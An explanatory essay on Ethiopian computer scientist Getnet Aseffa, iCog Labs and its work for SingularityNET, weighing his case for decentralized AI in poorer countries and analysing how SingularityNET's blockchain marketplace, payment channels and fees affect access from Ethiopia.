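# Getnet Aseffa on SingularityNET and decentralized artificial intelligence

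## Getnet Aseffa, iCog Labs and the work for SingularityNET

Getnet Aseffa is an Ethiopian computer scientist who co-founded iCog Labs, an artificial intelligence company in Addis Ababa, with the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel in 2013. Since 2017 Goertzel has led SingularityNET, which runs an online marketplace where developers publish AI services and users pay to use them. SingularityNET also funds research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. iCog Labs has supplied people to work on both the marketplace and the AGI research.

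SingularityNET's stated aim is decentralized AI, which many independent parties, instead of one company, would develop, host or govern. Its marketplace uses a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, so nobody needs a central operator to register a service or settle a payment. Users pay in tokens, tradable units on that ledger, which holders can also use in some votes. The AGI software is open source, so anyone may read, use and change its code.

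iCog Labs spells its founder's name Aseffa, but much of the foreign press writes Assefa. Lewton, in *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt*, an interview from the COVID-19 pandemic, describes Aseffa's childhood in a deprived part of Addis Ababa, with little electricity, clean water or health care. Two of his sisters died because the family could not find basic medicines. As a teenager he repaired cars, radios and computers in a workshop and wrote simple software for small businesses. His earnings paid for the family's school uniforms and books. Most of Ethiopia's public universities had no computers, so he served two years in the military to get into the Defence Engineering College, where he had 24-hour internet access and plenty of used machines to open up.

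A friend there suggested a *Time* article on the American futurist Ray Kurzweil. *Getnet Aseffa, the Ethiopian transhumanist betting on AI for development* (Koba, 2022) dates the article to February 2011. Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with AI by 2045, an event he calls the Singularity, from which SingularityNET takes its name. Aseffa told Lewton that he then read Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* three times in one week. He graduated in computer science in 2012, according to a 2015 report by Emeline Wuilbercq that Karas-Delcourt translated for the news site Worldcrunch.

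### A lab that lived on foreign contracts

The company started with $50,000 and four programmers, according to Undark's *In Artificial Intelligence, Young Ethiopians Eye a Fertile Future*. It was first called Addis AI Lab. Sources differ on when it was founded. Worth's *Artificial intelligence catches fire in Ethiopia* and the team page of Mindplex, an online magazine with ties to SingularityNET, both give 2012. But *iCog Labs Articles*, a collection on the company's website, records that the company celebrated its tenth anniversary in May 2023, which suggests it was founded in 2013.

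Mindplex also credits Hruy Tsegaye, now a product manager at the lab, as a co-founder. This is a bit odd, because in November 2013 Hruy Tseagye, apparently the same man under another spelling, wrote about the lab as an outsider for an Addis Ababa monthly and recalled his surprise at first hearing of it.

The lab's early research came from Goertzel, whose OpenCog project, an open-source effort to write AGI software, outsourced work to Addis Ababa. By the time of Tseagye's article, the lab had five research projects and one small commercial project running. So the lab was working on Goertzel's AGI programme about four years before SingularityNET existed. In a company profile from about 2018, Ethiojobs' *About iCog*, the lab said its programmers fixed bugs in OpenCog and added features, and also used OpenCog in almost every job they did for paying customers. iCog Labs has called its staff "core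 contributors" to OpenCog, and Worth called the company a major contributor, but neither gave figures for how much it contributed.

Almost all of iCog Labs' paying customers were abroad. Hershey, the chocolate company, bought a program that predicted trends from past data. The Canadian retailer BuildDirect ordered a customer-service chatbot in 2017, and Stevia First, a biotechnology firm, wanted to know which genes are relevant to ageing and diabetes. The lab became famous for writing part of the software behind the humanoid robot Sophia for Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. Koba credits the lab with Sophia's whole "cognitive engine", but the lab's own profile on Ethiojobs lists only vision, eye-tracking and voice-identification software for Hanson's robots.

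By late 2015 iCog Labs turned over almost 140,000 euros a year, according to Karas-Delcourt's translation of Wuilbercq's report. If Worth's undated count of 25 engineers belongs to the same period, that is about 5,600 euros per engineer, before rent or equipment. The state gave the lab nothing, although it had put 87 million euros into a technology park. In the early days, developers lost hundreds of lines of code to power cuts, until they learned to back up almost every minute. The company kept its servers in Germany for safety. In June 2019 the authorities cut the internet nationwide to stop students cheating in exams. In an article reprinted in *iCog Labs Articles*, a reporter describes finding Aseffa in his office, wondering why his laptop would not connect.

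The lab also paid for a project of its own. In 2015 it had ten programmers working on Yanetu, an Android app in which an animated Ethiopian teacher taught reading, writing and basic mathematics. Aseffa hoped to give away tablets with the app in rural areas, but Karas-Delcourt notes that he needed more funding to do so.

### Building the marketplace

When SingularityNET began in 2017, it could draw on a team that Goertzel had already worked with for four years. In a 2018 interview with Africanews, Aseffa described the platform as something the lab was building, saying, "We are a core participant of this one." It is one of his few published remarks on SingularityNET. The lab went further in its Ethiojobs profile from about the same time, describing itself as "in charge of developing this system" along with engineers in Russia, Hong Kong and other countries.

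Both statements come from the lab, and one appeared on a job board, where companies have an incentive to look impressive. They also differ somewhat on the lab's role, since one describes it as a core participant and the other as the party in charge. Neither includes a contract value, a list of components or the number of engineers.

The lab's size at the time roughly limits how much of the work it could have done. According to the same profile, it had 21 full-time programmers and engineers and more than 30 part-time juniors. They also worked on Hanson's robots, the BuildDirect chatbot, OpenCog, and MOZI, a tool for analysing genetic data ordered by a Hong Kong client. Even if half of the full-time staff worked on the marketplace, that would be about ten people. Ten engineers can matter a great deal to a young software project, so it is plausible that the lab was a "core participant", but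 less plausible that it ran the whole job.

Goertzel was on both sides of the arrangement. He is a co-founder of iCog Labs, which lists him as chief scientific advisor on an undated page of its website, and Mindplex names him as chief executive of both the SingularityNET Foundation and the OpenCog Foundation. He had also been chief scientist at Hanson Robotics. Several of the lab's best-known relationships were therefore with organizations where he held senior posts, which makes them weaker evidence of outside demand than the Hershey or BuildDirect contracts. Mindplex writes of "SingularityNET's iCog Labs", as if SingularityNET owned the lab, but the lab presents SingularityNET as a partner.

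### Research on Hyperon

A second line of work is on Hyperon, the rebuilt version of OpenCog and the centre of SingularityNET's AGI research. Hyperon is still early in development. The ASI Alliance, a group of blockchain AI projects that SingularityNET co-founded in 2024, presented Hyperon's "Alpha 1" release at the Web Summit in Lisbon. iCog Labs lists three Hyperon-related projects on its current site.

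- MOSES breeds computer programs. It generates many candidates, keeps and varies those that fit the data best, and ends, as Open Hub describes it, with a compact program that a person can read.
- OpenPsi gives an AI system something like motives and moods that influence its decisions, following a theory by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner.
- The Pattern Miner searches Hyperon's store of knowledge, the Atomspace, for structures that are frequent or surprising.

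MOSES and the Pattern Miner both predate Hyperon, and the lab's task, at least for the Pattern Miner, is to port the older code to Hyperon. The code is public. According to the notes in iCog Labs' *Hyperon Pattern Miner*, the program first collects simple patterns that occur at least a minimum number of times, then makes them more specific and combines them into larger ones. A separate part scores how surprising a pattern is. It splits the pattern into pieces, estimates how often the whole would occur if the pieces were independent, and measures how far the actual frequency is from that estimate. A large gap suggests that the pieces are connected. When the notes were written, both parts ran separately but the developers had not yet joined them, and they had published no releases.

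The repository is better evidence than a company profile because anyone can inspect it. It shows that people at the lab did AGI engineering on a component that was still unfinished. But one repository can't show how much of Hyperon came from Addis Ababa.

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), the main paper on the system, doesn't settle the matter either. It attributes most of the work to "a small group of developers associated with SingularityNET and True AGI", a company that sells Hyperon to businesses. That group may or may not include engineers at iCog Labs. The title page lists fourteen authors but gives an affiliation only for Goertzel, and the paper states that its author list is not a list of Hyperon's creators. On this evidence, iCog Labs did contribute to Hyperon, but how much is unknown.

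### Products for related ventures

The lab also builds products for companies around SingularityNET. Of these companies, Rejuve.Bio, which studies ageing, has the oldest ties to Addis Ababa. The lab was already using MOSES on genetic data for Stevia First and MOZI, and OpenCog lists MOZI and Rejuve.Bio together as its ventures into genomics. Goertzel and colleagues describe Rejuve Biotech as a SingularityNET initiative that analysed the DNA of flies living five to eight times longer than ordinary ones, hoping to find which causes of their longevity also apply to people. The lab's contribution, according to its website, is a research platform that links scattered biological data and generates hypotheses from it.

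Mindplex is a media platform with Tsegaye as chief executive and Goertzel as editor-in-chief, and several of its developers are Ethiopian. For NuNet, the lab has worked on a system that finds idle capacity on people's computers and phones so the owners can rent it out for a monthly income. In January 2026, the Ethiopian business newspaper Addis Fortune listed the project among the lab's current work. Of all these jobs, it is the most similar to the marketplace, since the computing power would come from many small owners instead of one large data centre.

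### The other iCog

iCog Labs is often confused with iCog Anyone Can Code, a separate organisation that teaches children and young people to program and now usually goes by iCog. Betelhem Dessie heads the organisation, which grew out of the lab's coding clubs. When Undark met her in 2018, she was a project coordinator for one of the lab's competitions. Shega's *DigiTruck to Equip Ethiopian Students in Remote Areas with 21st-Century Skills* (2022) calls the training company a subsidiary of iCog Labs. Addis Standard's *DigiTruck Ethiopia launched* describes the training company as East Africa's first private AI research company, which is the lab's description of itself. Humeau (2025), in *AI in Ethiopia*, a report for the mobile industry association GSMA, thanks Dessie under "iCog" alone.

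DigiTruck Ethiopia is a mobile classroom in a converted 12-metre container that the training company launched in November 2022 with Huawei and the Ministry of Education. It carries laptops, robotics kits and 3D printers. The partners planned to visit nine cities and towns and teach 3,500 students, 70 per cent from public schools, as part of a seven-year tour. Huawei supplied the truck and every device in it, according to Addis Fortune's *DigiTruck to Hit the Roads Reaching Nine Cities* (2022). None of the three outlets that covered the launch named SingularityNET as a sponsor, so DigiTruck is poor evidence of what SingularityNET has paid for in Ethiopia.

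### The lab today

iCog Labs had 154 employees before the pandemic. When Addis Fortune interviewed Tsegaye for its article of 10 January 2026, the lab had 55 employees, half as many freelancers as before, and four active projects. The newspaper partly attributes the decline to remote work. Once foreign companies got used to hiring on contract, skilled Ethiopians could deal with them directly, and iCog, which had made its money as an intermediary, found it harder to keep its clients. The lab is now turning to Ethiopian customers. "Despite our reputation, we don't have our own product," Tsegaye said, adding that making one would be the next step.

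On its website, as it stood in November 2026, iCog Labs claims "200+" experts and gives its locations as Dubai and Addis Ababa. The published figures for the lab's size look like this:

| Date | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4 programmers | Undark |
| Early years, undated | 25 engineers | Worth |
| About 2018 | 21 full-time, more than 30 part-time | Ethiojobs |
| Before the pandemic | 154 employees | Addis Fortune |
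| During the pandemic | More than 100 programmers | Lewton |
| January 2026 | 55 employees | Addis Fortune |
| November 2026 | "200+" experts | iCog Labs |

Neither the newspaper nor the lab explains the jump from 55 to more than 200 within a year. The lab doesn't define "experts", which may not mean employees. The January figure is the safer one for the number of employees because it was attributed to a named manager in an unflattering story.

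The website also lists Rejuve.Bio, Mindplex and a research assistant, Qwestor, as products, which seems to contradict Tsegaye. He most likely meant products the lab owns and sells itself. Rejuve.Bio, at least, belongs to SingularityNET's family of ventures, and the site does not list Yanetu, the lab's early attempt at its own product.

Aseffa may well still run iCog Labs, but no recent dated source confirms it. Undark called him founder and chief executive in 2018, and an undated page on the lab's website lists him as CEO. The newer home page names him only as a founder, alongside Goertzel.

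## Aseffa's argument for spreading AI beyond large companies and rich countries

Aseffa thinks AI will do more good if many people can build with it than if a few governments and companies control it. He made this case in interviews, a few sentences at a time, between 2013 and the COVID-19 pandemic. The fullest versions are in two articles that the journalist Thomas Lewton wrote or co-wrote, *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt* and the 2018 report in Undark. Put together, his remarks amount to an argument with five premises:

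1. AI is powerful enough to do great good or to destroy much of what people value.
2. If only a few governments or companies understand AI, they will decide whether to use it well or badly, and everyone else will depend on them.
3. Open-source tools and education would let many more people build with AI.
4. This larger group would mostly use AI well.
5. Poor countries could then leapfrog, adopting AI without first going through the older technologies that rich countries used.

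Aseffa offers some support for the premises about concentration, open tools and leapfrogging (2, 3 and 5), but none for his claims that AI could destroy so much and that a large crowd would use it well (1 and 4).

Aseffa makes this argument without mentioning a blockchain, a token or a marketplace. His example of open tools was OpenCog. He mentioned SingularityNET in Africanews' *Ethiopia aims to become Africa's artificial intelligence (AI) giant* (2018), but only to show that his lab was at the leading edge. Someone could therefore accept all five premises and still see no need for SingularityNET, since free code on a public website might be enough. Aseffa also gave a two-part interview to the podcast Habesha in Tech in January 2023. Its description lists funding, mentorship and technology for social good among the topics, but doesn't mention open source or SingularityNET.

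### Power in a few hands

Aseffa compares technology to a sword that can cut onions or people. He told Lewton that AI tools could wipe out society, culture and everything else people value, but Lewton's article doesn't explain how. Lewton's own, milder example is that AI tools that monitored the coronavirus could also help an authoritarian government control its citizens. The milder example is enough for the rest of the argument, because who controls AI is important if AI matters a lot.

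Aseffa cites spending as evidence that AI is concentrated. Google, Facebook, the Russian government and the Chinese Communist Party were all investing in AI, he told Undark. "Not a hundred thousand dollars like us," he said, "but a million billion dollars." He was joking about the second figure, but they were investing far more.

The biggest spenders will decide how everyone else uses AI only if paying for a system also lets them set the terms of its use, and the spending gap alone doesn't show that it does. A company can probably set those terms when the system runs on its own servers, because it can raise the price or cut a customer off. It probably has less control over open-weight models, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters and the company can't easily take them back.

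The same gap is a problem for his faith in open tools. "If you have a laptop and a brain you can do AI," he told Undark, before adding an internet connection to the list. But if a laptop is enough, it's hard to see why Google needs to spend billions. The two remarks are consistent if they describe different jobs, since training a leading model takes a huge budget, while adapting one to a local problem may take little more than a laptop. On that reading, open tools would reduce the dependence that worries Aseffa but not end it, because a programmer in Addis Ababa would still rely on whoever trains the next model and chooses to release it.

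Others share his view of open tools. *Open Forum #67 Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa's Digital Economy* (Digital Watch, 2025) summarises a panel with speakers from Meta, the German development agency GIZ and the African Union. They all saw open-source AI as a major opportunity for Africa because it gives young innovators free access to tools they couldn't otherwise afford. Meta's agreement is unsurprising, since it had released open-weight models of its own.

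### The milk app and the Amharic tablet

Aseffa told Lewton about an "Uber of milk" started by a young man from Gambela, one of Ethiopia's poorest regions. The man's family produced only two litres of milk a day, for themselves, because nobody was buying. He won a smartphone in a competition and downloaded programming lessons whenever he had a connection. Then he built an app that recorded the number and location of cows in nearby villages. After moving to the city, he made a deal with the driver of a three-wheeled scooter, who collected surplus milk along the shortest route and dropped off cattle feed on the way.

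The story fits the premise about open tools and education, since someone with a phone and free lessons solved a problem that a foreign software company would probably never have noticed. But Aseffa is its only source and gives no name, date or sales figures, and one success doesn't show how many others tried. Nothing in the story clearly required AI either, so it supports teaching people to program more than it supports spreading AI.

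By Aseffa's own account, people need capital as well as tools and education. In 2018 he asked Africanews to imagine a child in Gambela who writes software and wants to sell it across Africa. He said the child couldn't get a loan or an investor because nobody in Ethiopia could work out what the software was worth. The investment office had no category for software developers.

Ben Goertzel came across a similar problem when he first visited Aseffa. In *Four Days at the Frontiers of Ethiopian Futurism* (Goertzel, 2012), he describes meeting a consultant who struggled because much local data existed only in handwritten Amharic, which no available software could read. He then learned at the Addis Ababa Institute of Technology that students had written many master's theses on machine reading of Amharic. Nobody had thoroughly tested or packaged their code, and it hadn't reached the people who needed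 it. This seems to me too common with student software to blame on Ethiopia, but it shows that training people doesn't automatically lead to useful products.

Aseffa's plan for education was Yanetu, the lab's animated teacher. Undark describes it as an open-source, Amharic-speaking program based on the same software as the robot Sophia. It was meant to learn each child's interests, abilities and learning style, and adapt its teaching to them. Aseffa predicted that a tablet would one day cost an African child no more than a book. Undark photographed schoolchildren learning to count with Yanetu, but didn't report how much they learned. Even if tablets became that cheap, someone would still have to pay for repairs, electricity and new lessons.

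The lab's ordinary teaching is further along. *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt* reports that its clubs and summer camps had taught more than 20,000 young Ethiopians to program and use the internet, and Koba mentions agreements with 36 universities. Aseffa thinks inspiration matters too. After Sophia's 2018 visit, he said in Africanews' *Sophia the AI robot says Ethiopia is a special country* (2018) that children had begun to think "we are not locked in Ethiopia". These figures and remarks show how many people the lab reached, but not what those people went on to build.

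### Would a larger crowd use AI well?

Aseffa trusts the crowd because of what he calls "humanity's cumulative positive attitude", but he gives no evidence for it. The idea has some appeal, because the members of a small group can all make the same mistake, while a large and varied group will probably include people who notice a harm and try to stop it.

If AI really could destroy everything people value, a mostly decent crowd wouldn't be good enough, because one malicious group might do the damage. So the more seriously we take Aseffa's warning about AI's power, the less reassuring his faith in the crowd is. This conflict doesn't arise for uses like collecting milk, since a few bad milk apps would do little harm.

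### Skipping the factory

Aseffa's oldest theme is leapfrogging, or skipping stages of development. In November 2013 he told Tseagye that computer science has a pivotal role in leapfrogging, and that a high-tech economy would be the "absolute decider of the nation's future". Two years later he pointed to smartphones, which had given Africans internet access without computers. If Africans can't skip stages, he asked, "when will we catch up, then?" (Karas-Delcourt's translation, *The Ethiopian AI Geeks Building Cutting-Edge Robots*). In 2018 he told Undark that Ethiopia shouldn't "start from steam and railways".

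Countries usually escape poverty by moving workers from farms to factories and then to offices, as South Korea and Taiwan did in the 1970s and 1980s. Aseffa would rather skip the factory stage and train a high-tech workforce. J.P. Singh, then a professor at the University of Edinburgh, saw an opportunity in this approach. He told Undark that mobile phones had spread almost everywhere, while industrial technology still hadn't reached some places. But he warned that political institutions have to catch up with any technological revolution.

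I'd put the weakness differently from Singh. Phones show that a poor country can quickly start using a new technology, but Aseffa wants Ethiopians to build one. The Tecno smartphones that Goertzel saw on sale in Addis Ababa in 2012 were assembled in Ethiopia from Chinese parts. So even Ethiopia's share in making the phones was factory work, the stage that Aseffa hopes to skip.

Automation complicates the plan further. Undark cited a McKinsey forecast that AI, robotics and digitization could displace up to 30 per cent of the world's workers by 2030, which is a reason not to rely on factory jobs. But programming jobs are at risk too. In January 2026 Addis Fortune reported warnings from industry experts that AI might write code independently within five years. That estimate already looks too slow, since by late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day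 or more. Such agents could help a farmer's son who wants an app, but they could also hurt a country that hopes to sell programming to foreigners.

### What his colleagues add

The link to SingularityNET comes from Aseffa's colleagues, and the arguments below are theirs, not his. Tsegaye, who was then working for SingularityNET, makes the main argument in his November 2017 essay *How Decentralized AI Can Change the Lives of Millions*.

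Tsegaye is more interested in who gets the money than in who makes the decisions. When Facebook bought WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, WhatsApp had about 50 employees, or $380 million per employee. Technology can create enormous wealth while employing very few people. Most Africans do the low-paid work that Tsegaye expects machines to take first. He proposes a platform that its community owns and governs, so that no central company can set the rules for its own benefit or take a share of every sale. He hoped SingularityNET would spread wealth more widely and let a small software firm in the Central African Republic afford first-rate AI.

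He adds that he knows of a city administration in eastern Ethiopia that paid $42,735 for a website built with Joomla. This example works against his argument, because Joomla is free, open-source software and its price can't have been the city's problem. The city either paid for scarce skills or overpaid, and a marketplace of cheap AI tools wouldn't necessarily fix either problem.

Addis Fortune ran a shorter version of the essay, Tsegaye Berehe (2023), when he was also an AI advisor to SingularityNET. It is more modest in one respect, describing decentralized technology as "just one piece of the puzzle" alongside education, governance and economic reform. It still claims that a small firm in the Central African Republic can now get top AI tools at a fraction of the cost, but doesn't name a firm that has done so.

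A petition by Goertzel, Tsegaye, the robot maker David Hanson and two others is closer to Aseffa's worry about concentration. As excerpted in iCog Labs' *The Future*, it calls for AI to be something "the whole human race is doing for itself" instead of something small groups impose. It requests transparency about how AI works and what people use it for, which is less than open source because a company could explain its system without letting anyone copy it.

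In a June 2025 article, Goertzel and Betelhem Dessie argued that large firms have little financial incentive to serve languages whose speakers have little money. Renata Avila of the World Wide Web Foundation had earlier made a related case to Undark, calling the power of the technology giants "digital colonialism" and recommending AI that local people program in their own languages.

Ethiopia is a partial test of this argument. By one estimate in Addis Fortune, only 12 to 14 per cent of Ethiopians speak English as a second language. Two software engineers founded a start-up called Addis AI (not the Addis AI Lab that became iCog Labs) and planned to test an Amharic app for job interviews on 5,000 students. More than 10,000 signed up in a week and crashed the servers. By January 2026 the company had 95,000 users and 450 developers connected to its partly open software, and was adding another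 Ethiopian language, Afaan Oromo.

This supports Aseffa's premise about open tools better than the milk app does, because it involves AI, a named company and some numbers. It also fits Goertzel and Dessie's point about money, since the company was still funding itself. But the newspaper doesn't report any involvement by SingularityNET.

### Food, water and health care first

Many Ethiopians have told Aseffa that advanced technology can wait while people in the country lack food, clean water and health care. Some of his relatives raised the same objection in 2015, and in 2018 he complained that the government saw such technology as a luxury. "It's not a luxury, it is crucial," he told Undark. He accepts that the state must invest in the essentials, but he wants it to support AI as well because he thinks AI can improve ordinary living conditions.

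Goertzel's account of 2012 gives Aseffa's argument some support. People at Goertzel's talk in Addis Ababa noted that even farmers with barely enough food somehow found the money for their phone bills. If so, poor people don't always put technology last when they spend money. But an AI laboratory, unlike a phone, may take years to become useful to a farmer.

The objection is about how to spend scarce public money, so it mainly challenges the leapfrogging premise and doesn't address the claim that concentrated control of AI is dangerous. It was a weak objection to iCog Labs, which took no state money in its early years, but it is a stronger one to the public support that Aseffa wanted.

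The government has since come to support AI, at least on paper. Its Digital Ethiopia 2030 strategy endorses the technology, and its Artificial Intelligence Institute works with more than 200 start-ups, according to Addis Fortune. But the same article reports that the World Bank puts Ethiopia in the lowest quarter of countries for AI readiness, partly because of poor infrastructure. The critics were right that basics such as infrastructure matter, if only because AI also depends on them.

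### AI as a cure for poverty

In *AI is not Africa's savior*, published by the Brookings Institution, Okolo (2025) criticises "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems. In April 2025 she attended an AI summit in Rwanda, where a report distributed at a session sponsored by Google and others called AI the "only way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. She points out that technology companies have a commercial interest in such claims, because African governments may be their largest customers on the continent.

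Her criticism applies to the strong version of Aseffa's leapfrogging premise, in which AI lets a country skip the slow work of development, but not to a weaker version in which AI is one useful tool among several. His "absolute decider" remark of 2013 comes close to the view she criticises, and he too sells AI for a living. In later interviews he was more careful and accepted the need for ordinary infrastructure.

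Okolo and Aseffa agree on other points. Okolo wants African researchers to lead the work and fit it to local conditions, for example with small language models that run on phones. She also thinks investment in AI could bring better electricity, internet access and schools, because AI needs all three. But this reverses Aseffa's order, since the country would build the basics in order to have AI instead of using AI to skip them.

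### Doubts from inside the lab

The harshest challenge to Aseffa's optimism comes from his colleague Tsegaye, who warns in *A Sceptical Approach to the Future of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a chapter from an unpublished book, that African rulers will use AI to rig elections. He expects them to get away with it more easily than leaders elsewhere because they can use force if people find out and few institutions could hold them to account. He says he knows a group of AI developers who turned down good money from a Latin American government to build a system for rigging an election.

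A 2017 World Wide Web Foundation report, which Undark cites, suggested that Ethiopia's intelligence services were using machine intelligence to break encryption and identify dissidents.

Aseffa could reply that this is why he fears leaving AI to governments. The evidence supports his premise about concentration, but it also counts against his trust in the crowd. A security service can download open tools just as a student in Gambela can, and it has more staff and data. Tsegaye, who writes "Humans abuse their power time and again!" three times in a row, doesn't share that trust at all.

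He also gives a reason to doubt that open tools will win users. He argues that most Africans choose free products, but prefer those from profitable companies such as Google, which make their money from advertising or data and can afford to hire the best people. Free tools without such a company behind them tend to be worse. If he's right, many people will go on depending on the large companies even when open tools are available.

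Finally, Tsegaye warns that AI may deepen inequality, because rich countries will benefit more and poor countries will lose more jobs. This challenges the leapfrogging premise, since Ethiopia could advance and still fall further behind. Inequality could also grow within the country, where Addis Fortune reports that mostly city dwellers have access to advanced digital tools. Tsegaye still concludes that Africa must prioritize AI, since he expects countries without it to fare even worse, and he thinks decentralized technology could narrow the gap.

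## How the SingularityNET marketplace works and whether it widens access

Tsegaye's hope that decentralized technology will narrow the gap depends on whether people in poorer countries can buy and sell on a platform like SingularityNET's. The marketplace's beta version went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 28 February 2019. The Sociable compared it to an app store for AI services, aimed at companies and developers. In a white paper from the same month, SingularityNET (2019) argued that everyone should share in AI's benefits, not just a few powerful organizations.

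### One transaction from start to finish

Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction, so recording each small payment there would be wasteful. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says SingularityNET added payment channels to lower these fees. The channels let a provider collect the money for many calls at once.

The money sits in an escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds a customer's tokens until the provider earns them or a deadline passes. *MultiPartyEscrow contract*, the technical description of this program, has an example in which each call costs one token. With the steps before it added, a sale goes like this:

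1. The developer writes a description of the service, including the address where it receives calls, and puts it on a file-sharing network. The registry, a public list on the blockchain, stores a pointer to the description.
2. The developer runs a daemon, a small program that sits beside the AI model and handles payment. The model itself needs no blockchain code.
3. The customer deposits tokens in the escrow contract and opens a channel to this provider, with 10 tokens in it and an expiry date.
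4. With the first call, the customer sends a signed authorization for 1 token. The second call carries one for 2 tokens, the third for 3, and so on. None of these messages goes on the blockchain.
5. The daemon checks the signature, the amount, the money left in the channel and the expiry date. If they are in order, it passes the call to the model and returns the answer.
6. After five calls, the provider sends the last authorization to the contract and receives 5 tokens. The other 5 stay in the channel for more calls, and the customer can top it up.
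7. If the provider never claims, the customer can take the money back after the expiry date.

Each signature covers the running total, so the provider needs only the latest one. Every signed message includes a counter, which the contract raises after each claim so that the provider can't cash the same signature twice.

This limits what either party can lose. A provider can't take more than the customer has signed for, and a customer who gets a useless answer can stop after paying for one call. But the contract handles only payment and doesn't check whether a translation is any good.

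### Who can publish and what stays centralized

According to SingularityNET's original documentation, any developer can publish a service and anyone with an internet connection can use it. In an early tutorial, the main condition on a seller's name is that it isn't already taken. So a programmer in Addis Ababa doesn't need an investor or a contract with SingularityNET to put a service in the registry.

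SingularityNET's developer portal describes the marketplace website as a way to browse "a curated set of services" from the registry, which means somebody chooses what visitors see. A programmer could still use SingularityNET's software tools to call a service that was in the registry but left off the site. An ordinary business looking for a translation service would probably never find it.

The registry hasn't always been decentralized in practice either. Built on Cardano, an undated directory of blockchain projects, reports that SingularityNET was using a centralized copy of it because lookups on Ethereum were slow and expensive. The models also run on servers their owners choose, which may belong to a large cloud company. If that company closed an owner's account, the service would stop working even though its entry stayed on the blockchain.

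### An invented example: selling Amharic translation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer in Addis Ababa sells Amharic translation for 0.05 tokens a call, and that each claim for payment on the blockchain costs her the equivalent of 2 tokens. If she claims for *n* calls at once, the fee per call is 2/*n*, and she keeps 0.05*n* − 2 tokens before paying for a server or electricity.

| Calls claimed together | Sales, in tokens | Fee per call | Left after the claim |
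|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | −1.75 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 200 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 8.00 |

She breaks even at 40 calls. The fee is a fifth of the price with 200 calls, but eight times the price with five. With only five calls, she would do better not to claim and to let the customer have the translations for free.

She could wait for more calls before claiming, but only until the channel expires. The number of customers also matters, because each channel links one customer to one provider and the claim in the specification covers one channel. If the 200 calls came from forty customers making five each, collecting all the payments would take forty claims and cost 80 tokens, for sales of 10 tokens. The system suits a seller with a few heavy users much better than one with many occasional users, and a new seller in a small market is likely to have occasional users.

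Customers have a similar problem. Opening a payment channel is a blockchain transaction, so someone who wants five translations pays a fee before the first one.

On a cheaper blockchain where a claim cost 0.02 tokens, the fee spread over five calls would be 0.004 tokens per call and would hardly matter. But the developer would still have earned only about a quarter of a token. Low demand can cancel the benefit of open entry even when fees are close to zero.

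### How much do people use it?

The most specific usage figures are a rough guess at best. They come from a weak source, CoinClear, an anonymous site that rates blockchain projects. It estimates that the marketplace has a few hundred registered services, many of them demonstrations or rarely used. It puts the number of active, production-quality services in the "low dozens" and calls their revenue minimal. CoinClear doesn't explain how it counted, and it calls Goertzel the creator of the Sophia robot project, although Sophia is Hanson Robotics' robot.

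SingularityNET's own reporting hasn't supplied the missing usage figures. Morano (2025), in *SingularityNET (AGIX)'s 2024 Report Highlights Advances in AI and AGI*, summarises the organization's annual report. He mentions $53 million for a supercomputer and 170,000 hours of audio for a music project, but gives no number of services, calls or paying customers. A press summary could easily omit unremarkable usage figures, but it would probably have included impressive ones.

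The project is still active. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, recorded a change to the daemon's code on 1 March 2026. It also counted 52 stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects they like. That is few for software that every seller is supposed to run, but stars don't measure sales, and a business can use the daemon without leaving one.

Claims on the blockchain are public, so in principle anyone could count them and improve on these guesses. The count would still give only a partial answer, because one claim may cover one call or a thousand, and someone would have to separate real customers from developers testing their own services.

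### What a review of AI tokens found

*AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) is the broadest academic assessment of projects like SingularityNET. Rischan Mafrur, an applied finance researcher at Macquarie University, compared ten projects by where their computing happens, what their tokens do and how they make money. In almost all of them, the AI runs outside the blockchain, which handles payments and records. The clear exception is Cortex, which few people have adopted. Mafrur, whose subtitle asks whether decentralized AI is an illusion, concludes that many projects copy the structure of an ordinary AI company and add a token.

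This finding is less damaging for access than it sounds. A thousand developers running a thousand separate servers would be decentralized in a useful sense, even if none of their models ran on a blockchain. The main drawback is that customers have to trust each seller. A large company can promise a certain quality of service and has a reputation to lose, while a stranger on an open marketplace may offer neither assurance. That probably hurts unknown sellers from poor countries most.

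His points about demand are more serious. Developers don't want to publish services where there are no customers, who won't come until there is something worth buying. He finds that many services on SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, a marketplace for data, differ little from what people can already get through ordinary websites, sometimes for free. Blockchain services may also cost more than those of the big cloud companies, and customers have to set up and manage a digital wallet and buy tokens before using them.

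Mafrur calls usage "modest" but gives no count of calls or customers. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes SingularityNET's adoption as gradual but steadily growing, which could also be true of a small marketplace. His paper is good evidence of how these projects are built, but his claims about how many people use them are only informed opinion.

### Selling and buying from Ethiopia

By one estimate, about 35 per cent of Ethiopians had internet access in 2024, so roughly two in three couldn't use the marketplace directly. Some might still benefit indirectly, such as when a clinic uses a translation service on their behalf, but that requires an intermediary with an internet connection, a wallet and a reason to help.

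An unreliable connection is worse for a seller than a slow one. During an internet shutdown like the one in June 2019, a daemon in Addis Ababa would receive no calls from abroad, and a power cut would have the same effect. The seller could also lose money she had already earned if a payment channel expired before she got back online to claim it. Renting a server abroad avoids most of these problems, and iCog Labs kept its own in Germany, but the seller then has to pay rent every month even if no one calls her service.

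The cost of hardware depends on the model. A small translation program may run on an ordinary computer, but large models need specialised chips that can cost tens of thousands of dollars each. iCog Labs' entire turnover for 2015 would have bought only a few.

In June 2022 the National Bank of Ethiopia announced that the birr was the country's only legal means of payment and that paying in cryptocurrency was illegal. Unless the bank has since made an exception for services like this one, an Ethiopian customer can't lawfully pay for a call in tokens, and a seller takes a legal risk in accepting them. A company with a foreign office, such as iCog Labs with its address in Dubai, may be able to take payment there, but a student in Gambela doesn't have that option.

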